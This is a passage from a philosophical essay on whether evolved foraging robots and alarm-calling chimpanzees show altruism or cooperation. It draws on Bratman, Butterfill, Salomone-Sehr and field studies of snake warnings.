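Such helpers exist because deciding when to help is difficult. Whether helping benefits an organism's reproduction depends on how closely it is related to the recipient, whether the recipient is likely to return the favour, and whether others punish those who don't help, among other things. An animal that tried to calculate all this would be too slow and often wrong. Piccinini and Schulz therefore expect evolution to produce shortcuts that work well enough most of the time. Social insects have fairly rigid ones, while other animals may assign values to different actions and choose between them. In the Lausanne robots, selection had set the weights before the trial began, so a robot on the poison had no decision to make.

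Even if automatic help is not altruistic, the robots did not necessarily have selfish motives. The unrelated robots that stopped lighting up near the food kept competitors away and gained points that those competitors would otherwise have won. Biologists can call this selfish because of its effect on reproduction. But the controller represented neither the robot's own good nor any other robot's. Calling these robots greedy is the same mistake as calling the robots at the poison heroic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about ants and termites, which presumably have no conscious intentions and so cannot intend to benefit themselves or others.

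The boundary between desires and automatisms is less clear than the cow example suggests. Someone who catches a falling child may act as fast as a reflex. On Piccinini and Schulz's definition, what matters is whether something in the person represented the child's safety as a goal, however fast they acted. But Piccinini and Schulz deliberately leave open what counts as a representation. On a very generous theory, any state that reliably varies with something represents it, so the robots' poison input would represent poison. The input still wouldn't be a desire, because it would represent where the robot is rather than what the robot should bring about.

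Piccinini and Schulz also distinguish altruistic desires by where they come from. A parent may have an inborn tendency to want to soothe a crying baby, which may have evolved partly because it benefits the baby. *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2018) calls this classical psychological altruism. Another person may come to want to help because others have rewarded them for helping, which the paper calls non-classical. Classical altruism is useful to an organism when the same desire to help is reliably beneficial from one generation to the next, so that nobody needs to learn it. Non-classical altruism is useful when organisms have to learn whom to help.

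The standard definition ignores where a desire came from. A child who began sharing toys for praise, and now wants other children to enjoy them for their own sake, has an ultimate desire for another's good and is therefore an altruist. Piccinini and Schulz also call the child an altruist, but one whose altruism has a selfish source. This seems right, since the source of a desire is separate from its object. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads them, they also count instrumental desires for another's well-being as non-classical altruism. An imaginary Mother Teresa who wanted to relieve suffering only to escape hell would then be an altruist, and the word would no longer mark the distinction most people use it to make.

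The robots don't count as altruistic on this second dimension either, because they have no desires whose origin we could classify. In colonies of clones, selection did favour controllers partly because of what they did for other robots, which is how Piccinini and Schulz think altruistic desires can arise, but it produced only a rule for switching on a light.

### What the word should mean

Biologists define altruism by its effects on reproduction rather than by desire, so they can accept everything said so far about the controller and still call the robots altruistic. Clavien and Chapuisat call this "reproductive altruism" to distinguish it from the psychological kind. Separating the two terms resolves much of the disagreement, because the robots that shared food were reproductive altruists but not psychological ones. Whether biologists should use the word "altruism" at all remains in dispute.

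Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, criticise a related definition from experimental economics. Under this "behavioural" definition, an act is altruistic if the agent loses something by it and someone else benefits. The losses and benefits may be money or other resources, and need not affect the number of offspring. Their counterexample is a person who accidentally leaves a cherished book on a bus. The owner loses the book and a stranger enjoys reading it, so forgetting the book is altruistic under this definition.

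A proposed alternative definition of altruism requires the agent to have the goal of benefiting another at its own expense, and good reason to expect both the benefit and the cost. Under this definition, someone who rescues a stranger from a burning house acts altruistically even if they unexpectedly receive a large reward. Buying a lottery ticket in the hope of winning is not altruistic, even if the money will probably go to a charity.

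| Case | Biological altruism | Behavioural altruism | Psychological altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot shares its food in the 2011 experiment | Yes | Yes, if points count as payoffs | No |
| A parent cares for their own child for the child's sake | No | Yes | Yes |
| A couple adopt a child they love instead of having their own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A passenger forgets a book on the bus | No | Yes | No |

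The forgotten book is less of a problem for biologists than for economists. The robots' food sharing spread only where enough of the benefit went to robots with the same controller, whereas a single act of forgetfulness has no history connecting it with the stranger's pleasure. Selection rules out the kind of accident that makes the book a convincing counterexample, even though it doesn't give the robots a goal.

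Schefczyk and Peacock also argue that "altruism" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a familiar example, because calling an act cruel roughly describes it and also condemns it. If calling an act "altruistic" similarly praises it, a purely descriptive definition leaves something out. Readers can still take the word as praise even when a scientist has defined it without evaluation, which may explain why they so readily accepted robots as "heroes".

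The argument is weaker as a reason for biologists to give up the word. Ordinary usage is too unsettled to decide the matter, and Schefczyk and Peacock themselves say that our intuitions about altruism are too indistinct for us to know from them what it really is in many cases. People can also use the word without approval, as when they say that a man's altruism led him to neglect his family.

The word's history supports the psychological meaning. Mendonca Junior (2023), in *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*, traces it to the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who put "altruisme" into print in 1851 and may have taken it from one of his teachers. Comte used it for unselfish instincts and motives, as the opposite of egoism. But Mendonca Junior doesn't think the standard definition captures Comte's meaning either, and objects that ultimate desires are nearly impossible to verify,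 because researchers can almost always suggest a hidden selfish reason for a helpful act, such as the pleasure of having helped. Mendonca Junior prefers to treat altruism as a virtue.

With people, we can usually establish that someone wanted to help, but it is hard to find out whether that desire was ultimate. This difficulty hardly affects the robots, because they had no desire to help, ultimate or otherwise. They also fail Schefczyk and Peacock's conditions, since the controller had no goals or expectations. We can therefore conclude that these robots lacked the human motive without settling how to define it.

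Computer scientists also have reason to be careful with such words. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what they still have to show. McDermott suggested calling it something like "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

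We can apply this test to the food-sharing robots by calling the output that shares food "output 3". One value of output 3 gives points to the robot and the other gives points to its companions, and controllers that favour the second value still spread when rb is greater than c. The new name doesn't change the evidence for biological altruism, which consists of points, copies and relatedness, but nobody would conclude from output 3 that the robot was kind.

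Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina gave similar advice to artificial intelligence researchers in *Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care* (2019). They were concerned about terms such as "theory of mind", which already have demanding meanings in the study of humans and animals. Using these terms loosely for machines makes it hard to tell whether a machine has the ability or only produces a similar result. "Altruism" carries an additional risk because it also has an exact technical meaning that involves no psychology, so a biologist can use it correctly and still mislead a reader who knows only the everyday meaning.

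Biologists nonetheless have good reasons to keep the term "altruism". It lets them compare ants, birds and robots by the same measure, which they needed to test Hamilton's rule on robots and apply the result beyond them. Some people object that the behaviour isn't real altruism because it helps copies of the same genes, or of the same controller, to spread. Sober and Wilson reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this would reserve the word for behaviour that cannot evolve. In the 2011 experiment, only sharing that failed to meet Hamilton's rule would then count as altruism, and selection nearly eliminated such sharing.

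The most practical solution is to keep the word "altruism" and add "biological" or "reproductive" wherever readers might think of motives. To call the poison warnings "altruistic communication" in this sense, researchers would have to show that signalling reduced the sender's reproductive success, not that the sender cared about its companions. Without such evidence, "cooperative communication" is the safer description.

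## Cooperation with and without shared intentions

"Cooperative communication" is a weaker description than "altruistic communication", but "cooperation" is also ambiguous. Biologists and engineers use it for behaviour with certain causes or results, regardless of what goes on inside the participants. Many philosophers who write about acting together also require the participants to intend to act together. The robots that warned of poison may therefore be cooperating in the biologists' and engineers' sense but not in the sense these philosophers use.

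### Cooperation judged by causes and results

Biologists who follow West and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that selection has favoured at least partly because it benefits another individual. By this definition, a scavenging bird whose landing leads others to food is not cooperating, because selection did not favour landing for its benefit to other birds.

Engineers want to know whether a group of robots does its job better. *Cooperative Mobile Robotics* (Cao, Fukunaga and Kahng, 1997) surveyed a field that had produced well over 200 papers in about eight years but few explicit definitions of cooperation. Under its own definition, robots given a task by a designer cooperate if some mechanism increases the group's total utility, which is roughly how well it does the task. The mechanism can be a communication system, a feature of the task, or just the way the robots' behaviours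 interact.

To count as cooperation, a mechanism such as signalling has to improve on what the same group would achieve without it. Suppose one robot alone collects five objects a minute, and ten robots without signals collect 40 because they get in each other's way. If signalling raises the total to 45, the robots are cooperating, even though each still collects less than it would alone. They are not cooperating if the total stays at 40, although that is eight times what one robot collects.

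Cao and colleagues doubt that their definition covers some robots that gather scattered objects by moving more or less at random. Such robots affect one another only through the changes they make to their surroundings, and there is no simpler method for them to improve on. Franklin took a broader view of cooperation in a panel discussion written up as *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997). He described a group of puck-gathering robots, each of which drove straight ahead until it met an obstacle, then backed off in another direction. Franklin calls this cooperation without the intention to cooperate, because the robots seem to an observer to be working together although each only follows its own routine.

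Doran's definition requires agents to meet at least one of two conditions:

- They have a goal in common that none of them could achieve alone, and their actions tend to achieve it.
- Their actions help to achieve other agents' goals as well as their own.

The goals can be implicit, so an observer may assign them to machines that represent no goals. Two robots carrying a large object meet the common-goal condition. Two robots building towers of different colours meet the condition about each other's goals if they pass each other the bricks they need. Doran adds that such help can be useless, for example if the robots spend so long working out how to help that they never finish the towers. They would still have cooperated by Doran's definition, but not by Cao and colleagues', which requires the group to do better.

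Norman, another member of the panel, objected that we can't recognise cooperation from behaviour alone. A driver approaching a lorry from behind sees it move into the inside lane and thinks the lorry driver is cooperating, but the lorry driver hasn't noticed the car and is only heading for the next exit. Norman concluded that agents cooperate only if they intend to act together, which requires internal states that purely reactive machines lack. Engineers can still design such machines to coordinate well, but Norman would not call that coordination cooperation. *Multiple Mobile Robot Systems* (2008), a handbook chapter, similarly distinguishes "collective swarm systems" from "intentionally cooperative systems".

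### Bratman's shared cooperative activity

Norman's requirement draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described what he called shared cooperative activity in 1992. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its features:

- Mutual responsiveness, which means that each participant adjusts to what the other intends and does.
- Commitment to the joint activity, which means that each intends them to do it together, though perhaps for different reasons.
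- Commitment to mutual support, which means that each is prepared to help the other do their part.

Bratman explains these features in terms of the participants' intentions. Each must intend that they do the activity together, through plans that mesh. If two people intend to carry a sofa to the third floor, but one means to take the stairs and the other the lift, their plans do not mesh. The intentions must also be common knowledge, so that each person knows what the other intends, knows that the other knows, and so on. The intentions must describe the activity in neutral terms, such as "carrying the sofa" rather than "cooperating to carry the sofa", or the definition would be circular.

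The commitment to mutual support can be quite weak, since there only has to be some situation in which each person would help the other. A removal worker who would steady a colleague's end of the sofa, but would never stay late to help, could meet this condition. As Hoffman notes, each person may also help in exchange for help with their own plans, so shared cooperative activity does not require altruism.

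In Bratman's later theory, according to *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, the intentions also depend on each other, so that each person keeps the intention only if the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* says that people need only intend their plans to mesh. They can share an intention even if their plans don't mesh at all, though they would then have trouble carrying it out. Bratman also qualifies this requirement for competitive games, since two chess players intend to play a game together but each plans to win.

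Two people don't share an intention just because each intends that they do something together. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) adapts an example in which two gangsters pull guns on each other at the same moment and each orders the other to walk. Each intends that they walk together, but they are not walking together as two friends would. Bratman's account explains the difference by requiring each to intend that the other's intention be part of why they walk. Someone forcing the other to walk at gunpoint can't normally intend this.

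Butterfill suspects that even Bratman's conditions are too weak. In his counterexample, Ayesha and Beatrice are handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car, and neither is strong enough to steer alone. Ayesha wants them both to die and plans to force Beatrice at gunpoint to help her drive over a cliff. She loses the gun but realises that Beatrice intends the same thing, so she relies on Beatrice's intention instead. Beatrice reasons the same way about Ayesha, and all of this is common knowledge. Their intentions meet Bratman's conditions, but each woman treats the other's intention only as something to exploit.

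Butterfill admits that this is not decisive, because a defender of Bratman could insist that the two women are acting together. The commitment to mutual support does not clearly exclude the case either, since each woman would presumably help the other to steer. If we hesitate to call this cooperation, it is probably because neither woman cares whether the other acts freely, and Bratman's conditions on intentions do not directly require them to care.

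### One plan for two people

On Bratman's account, participants need intentions about each other's intentions. Butterfill suggests that people may be able to act together without them. Suppose two people have to move a table through a narrow doorway. Where each should grip the table and when each should turn depend on what the other does. In what Butterfill calls interconnected planning, each person plans their own actions, forms a view about the other's plan, and adjusts their own plan to fit.

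In parallel planning, each person instead asks "How should we move the table?" and makes a plan that covers both people's actions. Neither has to think about the other's plan. The method works only if the two plans match, which is likely when there is only one sensible way through the door. If there are several, each may plan for the other to walk backwards.

Butterfill argues that parallel planning could underlie collective agency, though he does not claim that it always does. His argument rests partly on evidence about how the brain represents movements during joint action. Parallel planning is less demanding than Bratman's account because it requires no thoughts about another person's thoughts, but participants must still be able to plan for someone else's body as well as their own.

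### Cooperation without a shared intention

In *Cooperation*, the philosopher Jules Salomone-Sehr argues that people can cooperate without sharing an intention. One example is a large firm in which the director makes every decision alone. An assembly-line worker may do the job well without caring about the firm's profits or knowing how the work fits into the process. The worker is still cooperating with colleagues, though only the director has a plan that covers what they all do.

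In another example, two friends are at a climbing wall. Dominique wants to practise teaching, so she starts telling Claude which holds to grab. Claude would rather be left alone, but he follows her instructions to avoid upsetting her. She names holds she thinks are out of his reach because she wants him to notice nearer ones, while he stretches for the distant holds to get a better workout. They share no intention, not even about which holds he should grab, but Salomone-Sehr thinks they are clearly cooperating.

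Salomone-Sehr proposes that agents cooperate if and only if they meet two conditions:

- Their activities are coordinated, which means that they interlock in the service of a common purpose.
- No participant undermines another's agency as part of the activity, for instance by coercing or exploiting them.

Two people who separately pick up bottles on the same beach are not coordinated in Salomone-Sehr's sense, because their activities do not interlock, even though they have the same purpose. Two boxers in a clinch are not coordinated either, because each is trying to frustrate the other, even though they respond closely to each other's movements.

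The participants do not have to intend the common purpose. Someone may drive below the speed limit only to avoid a fine, although the purpose of driving at that speed is to prevent accidents. Similarly, the workers' activities can serve a purpose that only the director has in mind.

The agency condition explains why a shared intention isn't sufficient for cooperation. Prisoners of war and their guards might share the intention to build a bridge, but the prisoners aren't cooperating if the guards force them to work. Bratman also hesitates to call such work cooperative, although he allows that the prisoners and guards may share an intention.

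These conditions count commuters who steer around one another in a crowded station as cooperating, whereas on Bratman's account they merely adjust to each other. The obvious objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Salomone-Sehr accepts the result and points out that station staff might thank the commuters for their cooperation. That is weak evidence, because officials also thank people for cooperating when they had no choice, and Salomone-Sehr's own definition doesn't count that as cooperation. The example of the firm supports the definition better. It would be strange to say that people who work together every day do not cooperate because some of them are indifferent to the firm's goals.

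### A colony, a box and a sofa

We can compare the accounts by applying them to three cases. In the first, a colony of clones that evolved under colony-level selection signals poison. In the second, engineers have programmed two robots to drive towards a lamp, but a box too heavy for either to move alone is in the way. Neither robot can detect the other. In the third, two people have agreed to carry a sofa upstairs.

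| Account | Colony that signals poison | Robots pushing a box | People carrying a sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Probably | No | Depends on what selection favoured |
| Engineering (Cao and colleagues) | Not shown | Yes | Yes, if we apply it to people |
| Bratman | No | No | Yes |
| Parallel planning (Butterfill) | No | No | Yes, if each plans for both |
| Coordination without shared intention (Salomone-Sehr) | Only if the robots are agents | Only if the robots are agents | Yes, unless one coerces or exploits the other |

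The poison signals probably count as biological cooperation. The light had its own weights, so apart from chance, a mutation in those weights could spread only because of how other robots responded to the light. Under colony-level selection, those responses helped the mutation spread only if they raised the colony's score.

It is less clear that the signals were cooperative in the engineering sense. Colonies that signalled poison seem to have scored no better than colonies without lights. This is consistent with the biological verdict, because selection compared colonies within one population. Once the robots had come to avoid blue light, a colony that lit up at the poison could outscore its rivals, even if the whole population did no better than one that had never had lights. Switching off the lights in an evolved colony would show whether the signals helped it. Colonies that signalled food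 met the engineering definition more clearly, because they did much better than colonies without lights. On Doran's definition, both kinds of colony cooperate if we assign each robot the implicit goal of scoring points, because its light helps others achieve that goal.

The robots pushing the box have no history of selection, so they do not cooperate in the biological sense. If the engineers had evolved the controllers and rewarded both robots whenever the box moved, the same behaviour could count as cooperation in that sense. For an engineer, the robots cooperate whatever their history, because together they move a box that neither can move alone. Cao and colleagues note that robots can achieve this without knowing of each other's existence.

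Neither the colony nor the robots at the box satisfy Bratman's conditions. If we switched off one of the two robots at the box, the other would keep pushing, even though it could not move the box alone. A person whose partner dropped one end of the sofa would stop, ask what was wrong, and perhaps help to lift it again. Neither group of robots does parallel planning either, because none of their controllers plans even its own actions. A robot that compared combinations of its own and its partner's actions before choosing one would come closer to parallel planning.

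The people with the sofa meet Bratman's conditions if their plans mesh and each is prepared to help the other. They may also have made a commitment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* describes how one person asks "Want to X?" and the other says "Sure", after which each is entitled to rebuke the other for not doing their part. If one left the sofa halfway up the stairs and went home, the other could reasonably complain.

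Carrying a sofa together is the case that looks most like everyday cooperation, but it is the hardest to classify biologically. Natural selection did not favour carrying sofas, though it may have favoured a general willingness to help with heavy work, partly because this benefited others. We can't find out whether it did by watching two people on a staircase.

### Whether robots are agents

Salomone-Sehr's conditions concern agents, and it is debatable whether robots are agents. Engineers apply the word to almost any robot or program that does something. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, defend a stricter definition from enactivism, an approach that bases the study of the mind on how living things maintain themselves. On this definition, an agent must meet three conditions:

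- Individuality, which means that it distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity, as a bacterium does by producing its own membrane.
- Interactional asymmetry, which means that it changes its relation to its surroundings more than they change it.
- Normativity, which means that its goals arise from its own needs. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it would fall apart without it.

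Stapleton and Froese conclude that present robots are not agents, whether people programmed them or evolved them artificially. People decide where a robot begins and ends and whether it has succeeded. The 2007 robots drove themselves around, so they came closest to meeting the asymmetry condition. But a robot that spent the whole minute on the poison worked just as well afterwards as one that spent it on the food.

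A group of robots isn't an agent on this view either. Stapleton and Froese distinguish a group made up of agents from a group that is itself an agent. A flock of birds is made up of agents, but it probably has no needs of its own. If the birds stop following the rules that keep them together, the flock ceases to exist, and it has no way of adapting to save itself. An ant colony is a better candidate for being an agent, because the ants keep its food supply and temperature within certain limits and defend its boundary.

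Robots that interact can do things that none of them could do alone. Stapleton and Froese describe an experiment by Froese and others with robots that each had one artificial neuron. A single neuron of this kind cannot produce oscillations or chaotic activity alone, because oscillations require at least two variables and chaos at least three. When the robots interacted, their neurons produced both. The interaction therefore became part of the system that controlled each robot, though it did not give the robots needs or goals of their own.

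Artificial evolution didn't give the robots something to lose, even though controllers that scored badly disappeared. The researchers chose the scoring rule and did the copying, and no robot outlasted its generation by scoring well.

A better reply is that taking part in a joint activity may not require goals that arise from one's own needs. The workers in the firm can pursue the director's purposes without adopting them as their own. Their contribution depends on their ability to do their part and adjust to others. Some philosophers therefore argue that an artificial system can take part in collective action without being an intentional agent, as long as it pursues goals, anticipates what others will do and coordinates with them. On their view, it does not need to think about what others think.

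Unlike the robots, the workers have needs and purposes of their own, and they can resign. This difference affects whether a participant can be exploited or can care about the outcome, but it doesn't prevent a machine's actions from interlocking with those of others. Stapleton and Froese also weaken their own doubt by treating agency as a matter of degree and not excluding artificial agents by definition. A robot that had to find energy and repair itself to keep working would come closer to meeting their conditions than one that researchers maintain.

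It may therefore be more useful to ask which kinds of agent can take part in which kinds of joint activity. A system may react, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, or form intentions that it tries to keep consistent. Reacting is enough to meet the engineering definition, but Bratman's account requires intentions. Machines that anticipate their partners fall somewhere in between. A robot that predicted its partner's next push and moved accordingly would be a plausible participant in a collective action. The robots in the poison colony and at the box only react, so they are better described as parts of a coordinated system than as partners.

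### Cooperation without altruism, and altruism without cooperation

The biological definitions make it hard to ask separately whether a behaviour is cooperation and whether it is altruism. West and colleagues count all altruism as cooperation, while Floreano and Keller define the two so that they never overlap. Under Salomone-Sehr's everyday notion of cooperation, either can occur without the other.

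Salomone-Sehr describes a singing competition in which rivals have to perform duets but receive individual marks for singing in unison. The singers don't want to help each other, but they cooperate as long as neither tries to undermine the other. Norman describes two airlines that combine their routes so that passengers can fly from Paris to Edinburgh. Each agrees only because it expects to make more money. Behaviour can also be cooperative without being altruistic in the biological senses of those words, as a useful poison warning was among cloned robots under colony-level selection.

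Altruism can occur without cooperation. Someone who anonymously pays a stranger's hospital bill because they want the stranger to recover is acting altruistically, but the two people do nothing together. The food-sharing robots of 2011 are a similar case in biological terms, because the companions did nothing to receive their points and the sharing did not coordinate the robots' foraging.

Agents with different motives may perform the same cooperative action, such as passing a brick to another robot, so we cannot infer their motive from the action alone. Doran distinguishes agents that choose a cooperative action only because they expect it to further their own goals from agents that choose it for the good of the group, whatever their own goals.

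## Telling a fixed reaction from an aim to help

People often dismiss the question of a robot's motive by saying that the robot only does what its program makes it do. If so, we needn't examine the behaviour at all, because nothing that a rule produces could count as really helping. This objection combines three claims:

- The robot follows a rule.
- Someone else wrote the rule.
- The robot cannot do otherwise.

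To test these claims, imagine three robots in the arena of the 2007 experiment. They have the same 30 weights, and each turns on a blue light when it touches the black paper. A programmer typed in the first robot's weights, and artificial evolution produced the second's. The third robot got its weights from training, now finished, in which a program kept adjusting them in whatever direction earned more reward.

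### Following a rule

Each of the three robots turns on the light when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. But we can state a rule for anything that behaves regularly. A lifeguard who dives in whenever a swimmer is in trouble also follows a rule, perhaps one from a manual, and we still say the lifeguard helps.

The difference is what each rule is about. The lifeguard has to find out how the swimmers are doing to apply a rule about swimmers in trouble. The robots' rule is about black paper and coloured light, so they can apply it without any information about whether a companion needs a warning. This is a good reason to doubt that the robots aim to help, but it would not apply to a robot whose rule was about the needs of others.

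### Who wrote the rule

In *Can Robots Be Programmed To Care About Us?*, published by Mind Matters, the journalist Denyse O'Leary finds it unsurprising that the robots of 2011 shared food, since researchers had programmed them to do so. She argues that talk of robot "altruism" confuses Hamilton's definition, which he developed to explain social insects, with the human decision to show compassion. She considers feelings part of being alive, and so finds it unclear even in theory how anyone could produce them in a machine.

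O'Leary is right that there are two definitions, but the researchers did not program the robots to share. The same procedure nearly eliminated sharing wherever Hamilton's rule predicted that sharing would disappear.

A mother's tendency to rush to her crying baby also came from outside her, through natural selection. If a rule from outside could never produce real help, she would not be helping either. O'Leary could answer that the mother feels something for the baby, but that objection is about feeling, and it would apply just as well to a robot that had somehow written its own rules.

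A better argument is that programmers, unlike natural selection, have purposes. If someone puts up a warning sign at a cliff, we credit that person, not the sign, with helping walkers. Likewise, the hand-programmed robot's programmer wanted the other robots to keep away from the poison. The comparison doesn't work for the evolved robot, since the 2007 researchers never asked for a poison warning and often got a food signal instead. It also works less well the more a machine finds out for itself who needs a warning, just as a lifeguard is still the one helping swimmers even if an employer wrote the manual.

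### What a history of selection settles

A rule's origin does matter for the light's function. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait exists now. *On the Theoretical Motivation for Positing Etiological Functions* (2011) lists Larry Wright (1973) and Ruth Millikan (1984) among the philosophers who have defended this idea. Noble, de Ruiter and Arnold (2010), in *From Monkey Alarm Calls to Human Language*, give the example of a plant-eating animal that runs from any sudden movement. If its ancestors survived because this tendency saved them from predators, the function of running is to escape predators, even if none are left.

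The same light can therefore have different functions in the three robots:

- In the evolved robot, its function is to keep others off the poison, provided that selection favoured the light for this effect.
- In the trained robot, it depends on what earned the reward. If the reward came when companions avoided the poison, the light has the same function as in the evolved robot. If the reward came whenever the light was on over black paper, its function is only to be on there, even if it happens to save companions.
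- In the hand-programmed robot, the light has the purpose that the programmer gave it. It has no selected function unless the programmer tried several versions and kept the one that worked best.

A robot with these weights could also have appeared in the first generation of the 2007 experiment, when all weights were random. Its light would warn others just as well, but it would have no function on the selected-effect account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) contrasts this backward-looking approach with a forward-looking one, in which a trait's function depends on what it is disposed to do. On that approach, the first-generation robot's light might have a function.

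Two robots with identical weights and bodies will respond identically to any situation, whatever their histories, so no test of their present behaviour could show which one a person had programmed.

Millikan also explains meaning by a history of selection, so on her theory the random robot's poison input would represent nothing. But a history of selection can give meaning only to states a robot has. None of the three robots has an input that tracks whether a companion is safe, so no history of selection could give any of them a representation of a companion's safety.

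### Whether the robot could have done otherwise

In Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield*, the roboticist Alan Winfield says that being programmed to behave ethically doesn't make you unethical. But he says his robots are hard-wired, unlike adult humans, who can choose whether to behave ethically.

Each of our three robots will always do the same thing given the same inputs. It is an old and unsettled question whether a person with exactly the same brain in exactly the same circumstances could have acted differently. If helping depended on the answer, we would not know whether anyone had ever helped anyone. Someone who cannot bring themselves to leave a child in a burning house still helps the child. The ability to choose may matter more for whether the rescuer deserves praise than for whether they helped.

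It is more useful to ask whether an agent would have acted differently if the others' needs had been different. The rescuer would not have gone into the house if the child had already been standing in the street. This dependence on need distinguishes an aim to help from a fixed reaction, and we can test for it. An agent can show it even if it follows a rule someone else wrote and has no free will.

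### Four tests of a warning

If a robot warns others in order to keep them safe, its warnings should change when they stop serving that purpose. Floreano and colleagues did not run the following tests on the 2007 robots, but we can predict the results from the controller's ten inputs.

| Change in the situation | A robot that aims to keep others safe | A 2007 robot that signals poison |
|---|---|---|
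| No other robot is in the arena | Stays dark | Lights up on the black paper |
| The others already know about the poison | Usually stays dark | Lights up |
| Its light is broken | Tries something else, such as blocking the way | Does nothing new |
| The light no longer keeps others away | Stops or tries something else | Keeps lighting up |

The poison input is 1 on the black paper whether or not other robots are present. No input registers what another robot has already detected, whether the robot's own light works, or how others respond to that light. When the robot leaves the paper, the poison input fades and the light soon goes out. The input fades at the same rate even when a companion is about to drive onto the paper, so the light going out is not a response to the danger being over.

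The blue inputs could make a fixed reaction look like an aim to help. Suppose the weight from the poison input to the light is 0.9 and the weight from one of the blue inputs is −1. If a companion's light sets that blue input to 1, the sum is −0.1 and the robot's light stays off. An observer might conclude that the robot didn't signal because another robot was already giving the warning. But its light would also stay off beside a blue lamp, so the experimenter would need to test it with a lamp too.

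A population can adapt in ways that a single robot can't. If blue light began to attract robots to the poison, colonies that lit up there would score worse, and selection would eventually reduce the signalling, even though no individual robot had noticed the problem. The trained robot could change within its own lifetime if its training continued and the reward depended on whether companions stayed safe.

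One test on its own proves little. A porch light with a motion sensor goes off when nobody is there, and it has no aim to help visitors. Someone who does want to help may see smoke and shout "Fire!" without checking whether the building is empty, because shouting takes little effort and checking could waste time. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* (Schel, Townsend and colleagues, 2013) looks for agreement between several kinds of evidence, since an ape may call more in company only because company excites it.

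### Chimpanzees and the model snake

Dennett's orders of intentionality give three possible explanations of an alarm call. A zero-order caller cries out automatically, for instance because it is frightened. A first-order caller wants others to move away from the danger. A second-order caller wants them to know about it. Only the second-order explanation requires the caller to have some idea of what others know.

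Crockford, Wittig and colleagues (2012), in *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger*, looked for evidence of this ability in Uganda. They placed a model viper on the path they expected chimpanzees to take and monitored 33 individuals. Their companions had either seen the snake, only been present for earlier alarm calls, or done neither. Chimpanzees were significantly more likely to call when their companions had not seen the snake or had missed the earlier calls. The caller's arousal and the risk to its companions affected how fast it called, but did not significantly explain whether it called. Vergano (2011), in *Chimps warn their unaware friends of dangers*, reports that chimpanzees almost never alerted companions that had also seen the snake, and that they were about twice as likely to warn ignorant companions repeatedly as to warn those that had heard earlier alerts.

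Schel and colleagues objected that when the companions were ignorant of the snake, the caller had often only just discovered it too, so the additional calls could have expressed fear. In the most important comparison, callers that already knew about the snake called more to companions that had heard a call but not seen the snake than to companions that had seen it. This comparison used only a small part of the data, and a chimpanzee was always approaching the snake. A companion that walked confidently towards a viper might have alarmed the caller by its behaviour alone.

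Schel and colleagues used fishing line to move a model python as a chimpanzee came near. They tested 13 chimpanzees, including seven that they tested alone, at the front of a group and at the back. Two of the three types of alarm call met several criteria for intentional signalling. Callers gave these alarms when friends arrived, looked back and forth between the snake and their audience, and stopped only when the others were safe. Schel and colleagues took this as evidence that the callers wanted to influence others, but not that they understood what others know.

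The chimpanzees did less well on the test of falling silent when alone. Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, note that Schel's chimpanzees called no less when alone than in company. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* cites studies of birds and mammals that do pass this test, giving alarm calls only when others are present, but adds that most such research does not establish which mental process is responsible.

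In *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017) examined what the chimpanzees in the earlier trials did besides calling. In 14 of 37 cases, a chimpanzee moved to where it could see both the snake and a companion, and looked back and forth between them. It did so more often when the companion had not seen the snake and when a close associate was present. Whether the companion was approaching made no significant difference. In all 14 cases, the chimpanzee stopped only after the companion had seen the snake. The warnings also seem to have been useful. The companion passed within a metre of the snake in six of the 15 cases without a warning and in none of the 22 with one.

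Crockford and colleagues then replaced the companion with calls from a hidden loudspeaker, so the chimpanzees could not have been reacting to how a companion moved. Ten chimpanzees walking along a path heard a call and came upon a model snake about 26 seconds later on average. The call was either an "alert hoo", which chimpanzees give for threats such as snakes, or a similar "rest hoo", which has nothing to do with danger. When they saw the snake after hearing a rest hoo, the chimpanzees gave more alert hoos and looked back and forth more often between the snake and the loudspeaker than they did after hearing an alert hoo.

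This result weakens the objection about companions' behaviour but doesn't prove that chimpanzees understand ignorance. Crockford and colleagues accept that the animals might rely on learned associations, or might judge that an unseen companion is in danger without thinking about what it knows. Recognising the danger would be enough for an aim to help, because someone can want a companion to be safe, and act on that, without any theory of the companion's mind.

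Taylor and colleagues wanted to rule out earlier experience with snakes, so they used an unusually large mechanical spider of a kind unknown in the forest. Nine males first saw it alone. Five then saw it again in company, and four saw it again alone. The number that called rose from two to three among the five and fell from three to one among the four, but this difference was not statistically significant. The males in company did look at the spider for significantly longer, 18.8 seconds compared with 9.75. Every companion was new to the spider, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the companions' ignorance from the effect of their presence. Taylor and colleagues also couldn't assign the males at random, and those tested alone both times more often travelled alone.

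Together, the experiments make a purely automatic call unlikely, mainly because the chimpanzees kept monitoring their companions until the companions had seen the snake. The experiments don't show that a chimpanzee wants its companion to be safe for the companion's own sake, as psychological altruism requires. Chimpanzees warn close associates more readily, and may want to keep them alive because they are useful.

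### The least machinery a warning needs

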